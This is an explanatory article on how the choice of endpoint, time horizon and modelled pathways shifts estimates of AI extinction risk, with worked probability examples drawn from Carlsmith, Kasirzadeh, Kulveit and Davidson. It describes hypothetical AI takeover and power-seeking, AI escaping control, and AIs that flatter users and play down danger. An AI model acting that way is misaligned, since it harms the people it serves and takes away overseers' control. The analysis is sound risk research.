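# How the choice of modelled pathways changes estimates of extinction risk from AI

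## What an estimate of AI extinction risk contains

An estimate of AI extinction risk is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or, in many versions, some other catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. AI researchers, company heads and forecasters have offered such estimates for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic discussed the odds in public. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating them. The estimates differ widely, partly because people disagree about AI itself and partly because they count different things.

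A pathway is a causal route from AI development to catastrophe. Suppose that two analysts agree on a 5% chance of catastrophe through takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals that conflict with its makers' intentions. One analyst counts only takeover and reports the risk from AI as 5%, a single-pathway estimate. The other reports an all-pathway estimate of more than 11%, which also includes modest probabilities for people misusing AI to make weapons, a war that AI sets off, and a slow loss of human control without any single disaster. Someone who saw only the two totals might wrongly conclude that the second analyst was twice as worried about takeover as the first.

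To interpret either total, a reader needs to know which outcome, period and pathways it covers, the assumptions behind it, and the individual probabilities used to calculate it.

Those probabilities are degrees of belief, which express on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Nobody can calculate them from past frequencies, because there are no past AI extinctions to count. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to illustrate the difficulty. A player has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. The visible faces suggest a 1/3 chance of rolling a star, but the hidden faces could hold anywhere from zero to three stars, so the true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly like the uncertainty about the hidden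 faces. A probability of 25% may sum up plenty of evidence on both sides or hardly any. Someone with 0.1% certainty that catastrophe will come, 0.3% certainty that it will not, and ignorance about the rest also arrives at 25%, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The rules of probability still apply to such guesses and keep a person's numbers consistent with one another, but they add no evidence.

### The endpoint

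The endpoint is the outcome whose probability the analyst estimates. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic way of regaining it, though people may remain numerous and prosperous.

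Some risk categories are broader than extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and treats existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of it. To be consistent, a person's probability of catastrophe over a given period must therefore be at least as high as their probability of existential catastrophe. Their probability of existential catastrophe must also be at least as high as their probability of extinction, provided extinction counts as a form of existential catastrophe.

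The choice of endpoint also determines which pathways belong in the model. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, describes a project in which his team counted only the complete disappearance of the species. The team largely excluded nuclear war because it judged that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. It also excluded warming from carbon dioxide, since people could move towards the poles. Engineered pandemics only barely qualified, because a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction this way, an AI would need a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality and some way to reach isolated communities. The team also kept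 the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide.

If the endpoint is irreversible collapse, nuclear war becomes relevant again, because the analyst has to ask whether the survivors could rebuild. If the endpoint is disempowerment, a pathway that involves no weapons also becomes relevant. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing one decision after another to AI systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people would challenge or reverse them. An analyst can leave this process out of an estimate of extinction risk unless it eventually leads to everyone's death, but an estimate of disempowerment risk should include it because it is one of the main ways disempowerment might happen.

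### Horizon and assumptions

The horizon is the period within which the outcome must happen to count. Lengthening it can raise the probability but cannot lower it. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who doubt that today's language models will lead to human-level AI but expect human-level AI to be hard to align once someone builds it. They can consistently give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

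Time horizons are awkward for endpoints that involve permanence, because a civilisation that has collapsed and not recovered by 2100 may still recover in 2200. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that an analyst who measures failure to recover by a certain date report exactly that, and argue separately for any claim that the loss is permanent.

Many estimates are also conditional, meaning that they give the chance of catastrophe assuming something else is true. The usual notation is P(B | A), "the probability of B given A". For example, an analyst might see a 60% chance that someone builds highly advanced AI this century and a 10% chance of catastrophe if so. If the catastrophe cannot happen without such AI, its overall probability is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. The analyst can truthfully report either the conditional 10% or the overall 6%. Vermeer's project was conditional in a stronger sense, since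 his team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would try. Its findings are therefore not directly comparable with estimates that include the chance of an attempt.

Some assumptions are harder to specify. Participants in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considered asking for the probability of doom if developers built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One participant objected that developers will not use present techniques, so the answer could greatly overstate the actual risk, and people would still quote it as a forecast.

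### P(doom)

Most of these estimates are called P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes P(doom) as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Estimates labelled as AI extinction risk can differ in the outcome and time period they cover, even within one company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without defining that outcome or giving a time period. Amodei may be more pessimistic than Hubinger, or he may have a wider range of bad outcomes in mind.

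P(doom) can refer to the probability of AI takeover, of human extinction, of extinction because of takeover, or of the loss of all future value. A participant in the LessWrong discussion calls this ambiguity his biggest complaint about the term, and he expects these probabilities to be quite different. Someone who gives takeover a 20% chance, and thinks that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, has a P(doom) of 20% if the term means takeover and 10% if it means extinction because of takeover. The term also doesn't specify the pathway. Axios names two broad ones, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, and a P(doom) of 10% could cover either or both.

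In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Sean Herrington presents an online tool that makes some of these choices explicit. He and other participants in AI Safety Camp 2026 built a branching tree in which users enter their own probabilities. Users can also label the danger (such as an existential catastrophe, the death of everyone or the deployment of a bioweapon), the timeframe, and whether their numbers come only from their own model of how AI will develop or also allow for considerations outside it. Herrington cites Yann LeCun's figure for extinction, below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy's, above 99.99%. Different labels cannot explain a gap that large, but they could plausibly account for a good part of the difference between estimates of 10% and 25%.

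### Structure and parameters

A model's structure is its pathways, conditions and events, and how they connect. A condition is something that must hold for a pathway to run to its end. The parameters are the numbers the analyst puts into the structure.

Where several things must all happen, the connection is an "and", and the analyst multiplies:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), for example 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10.

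Where any one of several things is enough, the connection is an "or". The analyst adds, then subtracts the overlap so as not to count it twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), for example 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.13.

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses "conjunctive" for models built on "and" and "disjunctive" for models built on "or". The probability that several events all happen can't exceed that of the least likely one, while the probability that at least one of them happens can't be lower than that of the most likely. Real cases mix the two kinds of model, as does the accounting in Sienicki and Sienicki, where humanity reaches a permanent endpoint either through a civilisation-scale catastrophe *and* a failure to preserve or recover what matters, *or* without such a catastrophe. With a 10% chance of the catastrophe, a 20% chance that it leads to a permanent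 endpoint, and a 3% chance of reaching one gradually, the total is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.05, or 5%. An analyst who leaves out the gradual branch in effect sets its probability to zero and reports 2%.

Changing a model's parameters can have the same effect on an estimate as changing its structure. For example, an analyst might give a 50% chance that someone builds an AI capable of taking over and a 20% chance that such an AI does take over, for a total of 10%. One colleague thinks the 20% is too high and changes that parameter to 10%, which gives 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. Another colleague accepts both numbers but changes the structure by adding a condition, that nobody shuts the AI down in time, with a probability of 50%. This gives 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50, which is also 0.05. A critic would need evidence about how AI systems behave to change the first colleague's estimate, but would need an argument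 about whether the model should include a separate step for shutdown to change the second's.

That argument may well be correct. If the original 20% was the chance that the AI takes over after people have tried to stop it, it already includes the possibility of a shutdown, and adding the new condition counts that possibility twice. To correct this, the analyst can replace the 20% with the chance that such an AI would turn against people in the first place. If that chance is 40%, the longer chain gives 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10, which is the analyst's original estimate.

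### What the analyst holds fixed

The effect of adding a factor to a model depends on which existing numbers the analyst holds fixed. In the shutdown example, the total halves if the analyst keeps the 20% fixed. If the analyst instead keeps the overall probability of takeover fixed, the total doesn't change and the 20% has to rise to 40%.

Adding a route to disaster to a model can lower its estimate. The follow-up post by Herrington's team, also titled *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, explains that the branches at each level of their tree exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 100%. More weight on one branch therefore means less on the others. For example, a user might think only about worlds with a single dominant AI and give catastrophe a 20% chance in them, for a total of 20%. The user then recognises that the danger might instead come from many AIs together, gives that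 branch 40% of the weight, and judges catastrophe in it 10% likely. The total falls to 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.16, or 16%, because weight has moved to a less dangerous branch while the user's estimate of the danger within the single-AI branch has stayed at 20%.

Some analysts work with a rate per year instead. If the chance of takeover is 1% in each year, given that none has happened yet, the risk over 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If there is also a 50% chance that a permanent worldwide ban on dangerous AI takes effect after ten years and removes the danger, the risk falls to about 14%, which is the average of 18% without a ban and about 10% with one. The yearly rate before any ban is still 1%, but on average humanity is exposed to it for fewer years.

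The two analysts who estimated 5% and 11% had agreed on the overall probability of takeover, so adding a pathway could only raise the total or leave it unchanged. Suppose they had instead agreed on a 5% chance of takeover if no great war comes first. A 4% chance of a war that ends AI development for the rest of the period would then reduce the probability of takeover to 0.96 × 0.05, or 4.8%. The total would still rise, to 8.8%, if the war itself counts as a catastrophe, but it would fall to 4.8% if only extinction counts and people survive the war.

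## Adding a pathway to catastrophe

The analyst who put the risk from AI at more than 11% had four pathways in the model: takeover by a misaligned AI at 5%, misuse of AI to make weapons at 2%, a war that AI sets off at 1%, and a gradual loss of human control at 4%. The easiest way to combine them is to work out the chance that none of them happens. If they are independent, meaning that news about one would not change the analyst's view of the others, that chance is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The risk is whatever remains:

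P(at least one) = 1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.96) ≈ 0.115, or 11.5%.

Adding the four probabilities gives 12%, which is slightly too high because it counts some futures twice. In this calculation, a pathway "happens" if it would be enough to cause the catastrophe by itself, so more than one can happen in the same future. For example, a war and a takeover could both be so far advanced that stopping only one of them would not prevent extinction.

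### Upper and lower limits

An analyst who does not want to assume independence can still put limits on the total. For any list of pathways,

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is higher).

In the example, the total must be between 5% and 12%. It is at least 5% because takeover alone is that likely, and it would be exactly 5% if the other three pathways happened only in futures where takeover also happened. It would be 12% if no two pathways ever happened together. Two analysts could therefore agree on all four probabilities and still report totals that differ by a factor of more than two.

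Assuming independence gives a result near the upper limit because unlikely events rarely coincide. Takeover and gradual loss, for instance, would both occur in only 0.2% of futures. The assumption matters much more for a pessimist. If every probability were ten times as high (50%, 20%, 10% and 40%), the limits would be 50% and 100%, and independence would give about 78%.

A new pathway adds only the cases that the existing ones do not already cover:

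new total = old total + P(the new pathway happens and none of the old ones do).

Before the analyst included gradual loss, the other three pathways had a combined probability of 7.8%. If gradual loss is independent of them, it adds 0.922 × 0.04, or 3.7 percentage points. If half the futures with gradual loss also contain a takeover, a misuse catastrophe or a war, it adds 2 points, for a total of 9.8%. If all of them do, it adds nothing, even though its probability is still 4%. The analyst therefore needs to estimate how likely a proposed pathway is in futures where none of the other listed pathways occurs.

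This also limits how strongly a long list of pathways supports a high estimate of total risk. The EA Forum page on risk models cites Nate Soares as modelling AI risk in the "or" form, where any one of several conditions could cause catastrophe. Ten such conditions support a high total much more strongly if they would arise in different futures than if they would all arise in the same one.

### Common causes

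A common cause is a factor that makes several pathways more likely together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers fail to align advanced AI. If they fail, takeover has a 25% chance and gradual loss a 20% chance, independently of each other. If they succeed, neither happens. The overall probabilities are the same as before, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% and 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. But the chance of at least one is now

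0.20 × [1 − (0.75 × 0.80)] = 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.

An analyst who treated the two pathways as independent would get 1 − (0.95 × 0.96), or 8.8%. The estimates differ because the same failure exposes humanity to both pathways, so both happen in 1% of futures instead of 0.2%. With misuse and war added back as independent pathways, the total for all four is 10.7%, down from 11.5%.

The common cause lowers the total here only because the analyst keeps the 5% and the 4% fixed. Someone who had considered only takeover, and then realised that an alignment failure could also lead to gradual loss, would raise their estimate from 5% to 8%.

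Common causes also affect how much a safety measure reduces risk. Halving the chance of alignment failure would halve the combined risk, from 8% to 4%. Halving only the chance of takeover after a failure would reduce it to 6%.

Another possible common cause, according to Sienicki and Sienicki, is that essential institutions may come to depend on the same AI models, infrastructure or decision-making processes. Failures that would otherwise be separate could then occur together. They therefore caution that analysts can conclude little about the overall risk from blocking one step of one pathway until they have also examined alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

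### Branches that exclude one another

Adding a pathway works differently in a tree like the one from Herrington's team, where the branches are mutually exclusive kinds of world. Each branch contributes its weight (the chance of that kind of world) times its risk (the chance of catastrophe in it), and the total is the sum of these products.

Because the weights of the branches always add up to 100%, a new branch has to take its weight from the existing ones. The probabilities in a list of pathways to catastrophe don't have to add up to 100%. The four in the example add up to 12%, and a fifth can be added without reducing them, because most of the remaining 88% is the probability that nothing goes wrong.

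If the old weights all shrink in proportion to make room for a new branch of weight w and risk r, then

new total = (1 − w) × old total + w × r.

If the old total is 20% and the new branch has a weight of 25%, a 40% risk on the new branch raises the total to 25% (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25). A 10% risk lowers it to 17.5% (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.175). The total rises whenever the new branch's risk, r, is higher than the old total and falls whenever it is lower.

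That result depends on the proportional shrinking, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the old total of 20% came from two branches. In one, several companies race to build advanced AI (weight 60%, risk 30%), and in the other, one company has a comfortable lead (weight 40%, risk 5%). The analyst then adds a branch in which governments take over development (weight 25%, risk 10%). If governments would step in only to stop a race, the new branch's weight comes out of the racing branch and the total falls to 15%. If they would step in only where one company leads, the same 25% comes out of the single-company branch and the total rises to about 21%.

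If a tree has an "everything else" branch, a new branch can take its weight from there. This lowers the weight of "everything else" but leaves the other weights unchanged.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Slow pathways are a real example of an addition to the debate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that most discussion of existential risk from AI had concentrated on sudden events. She uses the term "decisive risk" for an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts this with "accumulative risk", in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

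On the decisive pathway, a single superintelligence causes the harm. It can reach nearly every important system and gets stronger with each resource it acquires. On the accumulative pathway, many different AI systems cause local problems. Each problem spreads only through the parts of society connected to it, but the problems make one another worse, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

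She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

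Much of this scenario is already on the analyst's list. The cyberattack could count as misuse, and the wars could count as war. The accumulative hypothesis mainly adds a reason why society might fail to recover from them. Suppose a huge cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening and, in a healthy society, would have a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse. The risk of collapse from such an attack is then 0.1%. Now allow a 30% chance that AI has already made society so fragile that the same attack would have a 20% chance of causing permanent collapse. The risk becomes 0.10 × (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 0.67%. It has risen nearly sevenfold, although the attack is no more likely and the analyst has added no new kind of disaster. An analyst who wants a separate entry for accumulative risk should remove the collapses that depend on this fragility from the entry for misuse.

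Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread everywhere, but weaker evidence that it can be permanent, since societies kept functioning. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She accepts that the model is complex but considers it more realistic than a story about one machine, and she calls for monitoring and for simulations to test the hypothesis. So far, the hypothesis gives analysts a mechanism to consider but little help in estimating the risk.

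*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) bases its estimates on the ways humanity might survive. The distinction also matters for estimates of this kind, since protection against a sudden takeover may not protect against slow erosion.

### Gradual disempowerment

A slow pathway can also lead to catastrophe without a triggering event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these systems have never been able to run without people. AI that does people's work better or more cheaply would remove that dependence, and people would lose much of their influence.

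Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. If AI replaces most labour, workers lose their wages and companies no longer have to produce what those workers want. Competition makes this hard to resist, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that does not.

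Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. This has been a safeguard for cultures, but once AI systems can produce and spread ideas themselves, an idea can flourish even if it is disastrous for people.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", one that gets its income from something like oil and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. The comparison supports the claim that a state would listen less to citizens it needs less, more than the claim that it could stop needing them altogether. Even a rentier state needs people to staff its police and army, so history has no example of a state that needs nobody.

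The paper argues that using one system to correct another shifts the burden onto the second system. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state was ceasing to depend on them.

The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In the absolute form, demand from AI-driven activity raises the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

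None of this requires an AI to seek power or disobey. Each system could do what its operator asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from human needs. The paper acknowledges earlier versions of the idea. Paul Christiano wrote of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019, and in 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a network of automated companies that trade with each other and no longer have a reason to protect people.

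The two slow pathways are easy to confuse. Kasirzadeh's ends in a crash, whereas gradual disempowerment could take place during an economic boom. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts both in one category, "gradual or accumulative loss of control". It defines this as a build-up of disruptions before a critical event, but its example is people losing their jobs to AI until they cannot afford to live. An analyst who gave that whole category 4% and then added a separate entry for gradual disempowerment would count the job losses twice.

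### New route or earlier stage

Sienicki and Sienicki treat gradual loss of control as a pathway of its own, which is complete only when people have no realistic means of taking authority back. It might instead be just the start of a takeover, with people handing over companies, armies and ministries one at a time until a misaligned AI has little left to seize.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that gradual disempowerment adds much of a separate pathway to catastrophe. He thinks the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He argues that if people no longer earn wages, some will still own capital, which well-aligned AI can invest for them, and that human consumers will still determine which culture succeeds. He also expects the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to have truthful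 AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose control, and to be few enough to coordinate. He adds that a slow process gives everyone time to respond. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

If that ratio holds and takeover has a 5% chance, the separate route has a probability of about 0.5%, which is the most it can add to the total. An endpoint that requires all of humanity to lose control excludes cases where a few people hold power, but an analyst who counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would have to include them, possibly at a much higher probability.

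Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In this scenario, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, and hundreds of companies compete to sell them. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so people ignore warnings while more and more resources go to things of no human value. He found this scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. One reason is that moderate misalignment might not last, because developers could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it.

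Jan Kulveit, replying to Davidson's post, disputed the claim that disempowerment depends on misalignment. He argued that an AI that serves an institution need not serve the people nominally in charge of it, just as much of what is done in the British king's name is not decided by the king. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power. Kulveit noted that part of the dispute is over the meaning of "alignment". Disempowerment can happen without misalignment if the word means that AI does roughly what its developer wants, but it is a failure of alignment almost by definition if the word means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

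That choice of definition affects the total. The common-cause calculation assumed that gradual loss never happens in futures where alignment succeeds. If it can also happen in those futures, the same 4% overlaps less with takeover and adds more to the total. With takeover fixed at 5% and gradual loss at 4%, the possibilities include the following.

| How gradual loss relates to takeover | Chance of at least one |
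|---|---|
| It happens only in futures where takeover also happens | 5% |
| Both happen only if alignment fails, and are otherwise independent | 8% |
| The two are unrelated | 8.8% |
| It happens only in futures without a takeover | 9% |

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* belongs in the last row. It describes disempowerment as a "Phase 2" problem, which humanity faces only after it has solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. Anyone who takes this view needs to specify whether the 4% is the chance of gradual loss once humanity has avoided takeover. If it is, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8%. The total is 9% only if the 4% is the overall chance of gradual loss.

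The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, assigns every extinction to only one cause. He gives a 35% chance of extinction because people lose control of one of the first AGI systems (AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas). He adds 50% for extinction because people gradually hand the economy over to machines, for a total of 85%. If an AI escapes control first and then builds an economy that leaves no room for people, he counts that in the 35%. The 50% covers only futures without such an escape, so adding the figures doesn't double count. If humanity avoids the first danger, its implied chance of dying from the second is therefore 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. Mistaking the 50% for an independent probability would give a total of 1 − (0.65 × 0.50), or 67.5%.

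A commenter asked Critch whether the second pathway was redundant, since technology powerful enough to replace the whole economy would probably kill everyone in some faster way first. Critch agreed that extinction by 2035 would most likely result from loss of control. But his estimate covered the period to about 2050, which allows time for the slower second pathway. That pathway would have added much less to a ten-year estimate.

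Davidson and Critch both allow for a slow route to catastrophe that does not begin with an AI seizing power, so their estimates differ mostly because they disagree about how likely that route is. Davidson expects people in power to see the danger and want to stop it, while Critch expects some people to accept machines as humanity's successors and help bring that about. Their endpoints also differ, since Critch counts only extinction, but this makes the gap harder to explain because disempowerment should be at least as likely as an extinction that follows from it.

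In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) questions whether the slow pathways would unfold as described. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it, and that their societies move towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is somewhat unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at length, although they mostly expect it to fail. But Jedlička is right that organised opposition has little chance of changing the outcome in either scenario, and an analyst who thinks it has a better chance should lower the probability of gradual loss.

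The same argument may also raise the estimate for another pathway. Jedlička expects that the approach of very powerful AI could provoke serious social conflict before the technology arrives. If an analyst therefore cut the estimate for gradual loss from 4% to 2% and raised the estimate for war from 1% to 3%, the total for the four pathways, treated as independent, would still be 11.5%.

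## Adding a condition that must be met first

Several conditions have to be met before an AI can take over, so instead of assigning takeover a single probability of 5%, the analyst could estimate the probability of each condition and multiply them. Joseph Carlsmith did this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and many later analysts have reused his chain of conditions.

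Carlsmith estimated how likely it is that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. He considered only "APS systems" (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and they make and carry out plans using a fairly accurate model of what they would gain from power over people. His argument has six conditions, which he calls premises, and he estimated the probability of each one assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

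| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
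| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness would be weak, mostly because narrow, specialised systems might do the work without those abilities. He gave a 35% chance of avoiding $1 trillion of damage, partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings first. He also noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than everyone losing control.

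He rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new probabilities for the individual premises.

### A seventh premise

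Adding a seventh premise with a probability of 80% lowers the estimate from 5.1% to 4.1%. Whether the estimate should fall depends on the premise.

If the new premise is that people fail to win back control, adding it should not change the estimate. Carlsmith's six premises already include *permanent* disempowerment, so if all six are true, people have failed to win back control. The seventh premise therefore has a probability of 100% given the other six, even if the analyst would have given it 80% when considering it alone.

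If the new premise is that the AI systems go on to kill everyone, the reduction from 5.1% to 4.1% is correct. An existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense can leave people alive, so the six premises do not imply extinction. But the 4.1% is then the probability of extinction, and the probability of existential catastrophe is still 5.1%.

The same reasoning applies to any condition a catastrophe requires, because the condition is met in every future where the catastrophe happens. An analyst who adds such a condition partway through the chain, like the shutdown step in the earlier takeover example, has to raise a later probability to avoid counting the condition twice.

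The analyst may have a good reason to lower the total, though. Someone who gave disempowerment a 40% probability without considering that the AI systems would depend on working power stations and factories might now decide that 40% was too high.

Splitting a step can also lower a total because people tend to give moderate probabilities to steps they know little about. If an analyst replaces Carlsmith's 40% step with two steps and gives each 60%, the total falls to 4.6%. With three steps at 60%, it falls to 2.8%. Each of the three would need a probability of about 74% to leave the total unchanged.

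### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

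The original 2% may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised when Trump won. According to Arbital, the more likely mistake is in the estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should raise the estimated chance of passing the next one. Forecasters may know this and still not raise it enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

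The size of this error can be large. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail: a company's own tests, government regulation and the emergency response. There is a 50% chance that institutions are generally competent, in which case each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. Otherwise each has a 90% chance. Before anything happens, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

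0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.365, or 36.5%.

A chain gives the same answer if the analyst updates the probabilities at each step. If the company's tests have failed, institutions are probably incompetent, so the chance that regulation also fails is 82%. If both have failed, the chance that the emergency response fails is 89%, and 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again about 0.365. The competence of institutions is a common cause, which raises the total in a chain, where everything must happen, but lowered it in the list of pathways, where any one was enough.

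A chain also gives too low an estimate if one of its steps is optional. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. In Carlsmith's chain, the $1 trillion of damage might also be optional, since AI systems could gain power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Suppose that, once the first three premises are true, there is an extra 5% chance of a takeover without such damage. If the last premise keeps its 95% probability, this route adds 0.208 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1 percentage point, and the total becomes 6.1%. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this reason, but he has said that almost any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI would include damage on that scale.

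Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all. Jeff Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics works (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method, but pointed out that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other promising route to revival. He admitted to a different mistake in his first version, which he had since corrected. It had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

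Kaufman also defended the method in general. Thinking through the steps of a project helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. Businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. This is good evidence that multiplication itself isn't the problem, but weaker evidence about AI risk, because a business can measure how many customers complete each step, while nobody can measure how often AI systems that do $1 trillion of damage go on to disempower humanity.

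### Leaving out a real condition

An argument can also leave out necessary conditions. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into a few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. If an analyst forgot that people need a reason to build APS systems and left the other five probabilities unchanged, the total would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%. A reader who considered only a vivid story of takeover might overlook several such conditions.

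In his replies to a review by Nate Soares, Carlsmith gives an extreme case in which an analyst should multiply several small probabilities. The prediction is that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He argues that the number of steps should match the number of separate uncertainties in the subject, so neither a long chain nor a short one is automatically better.

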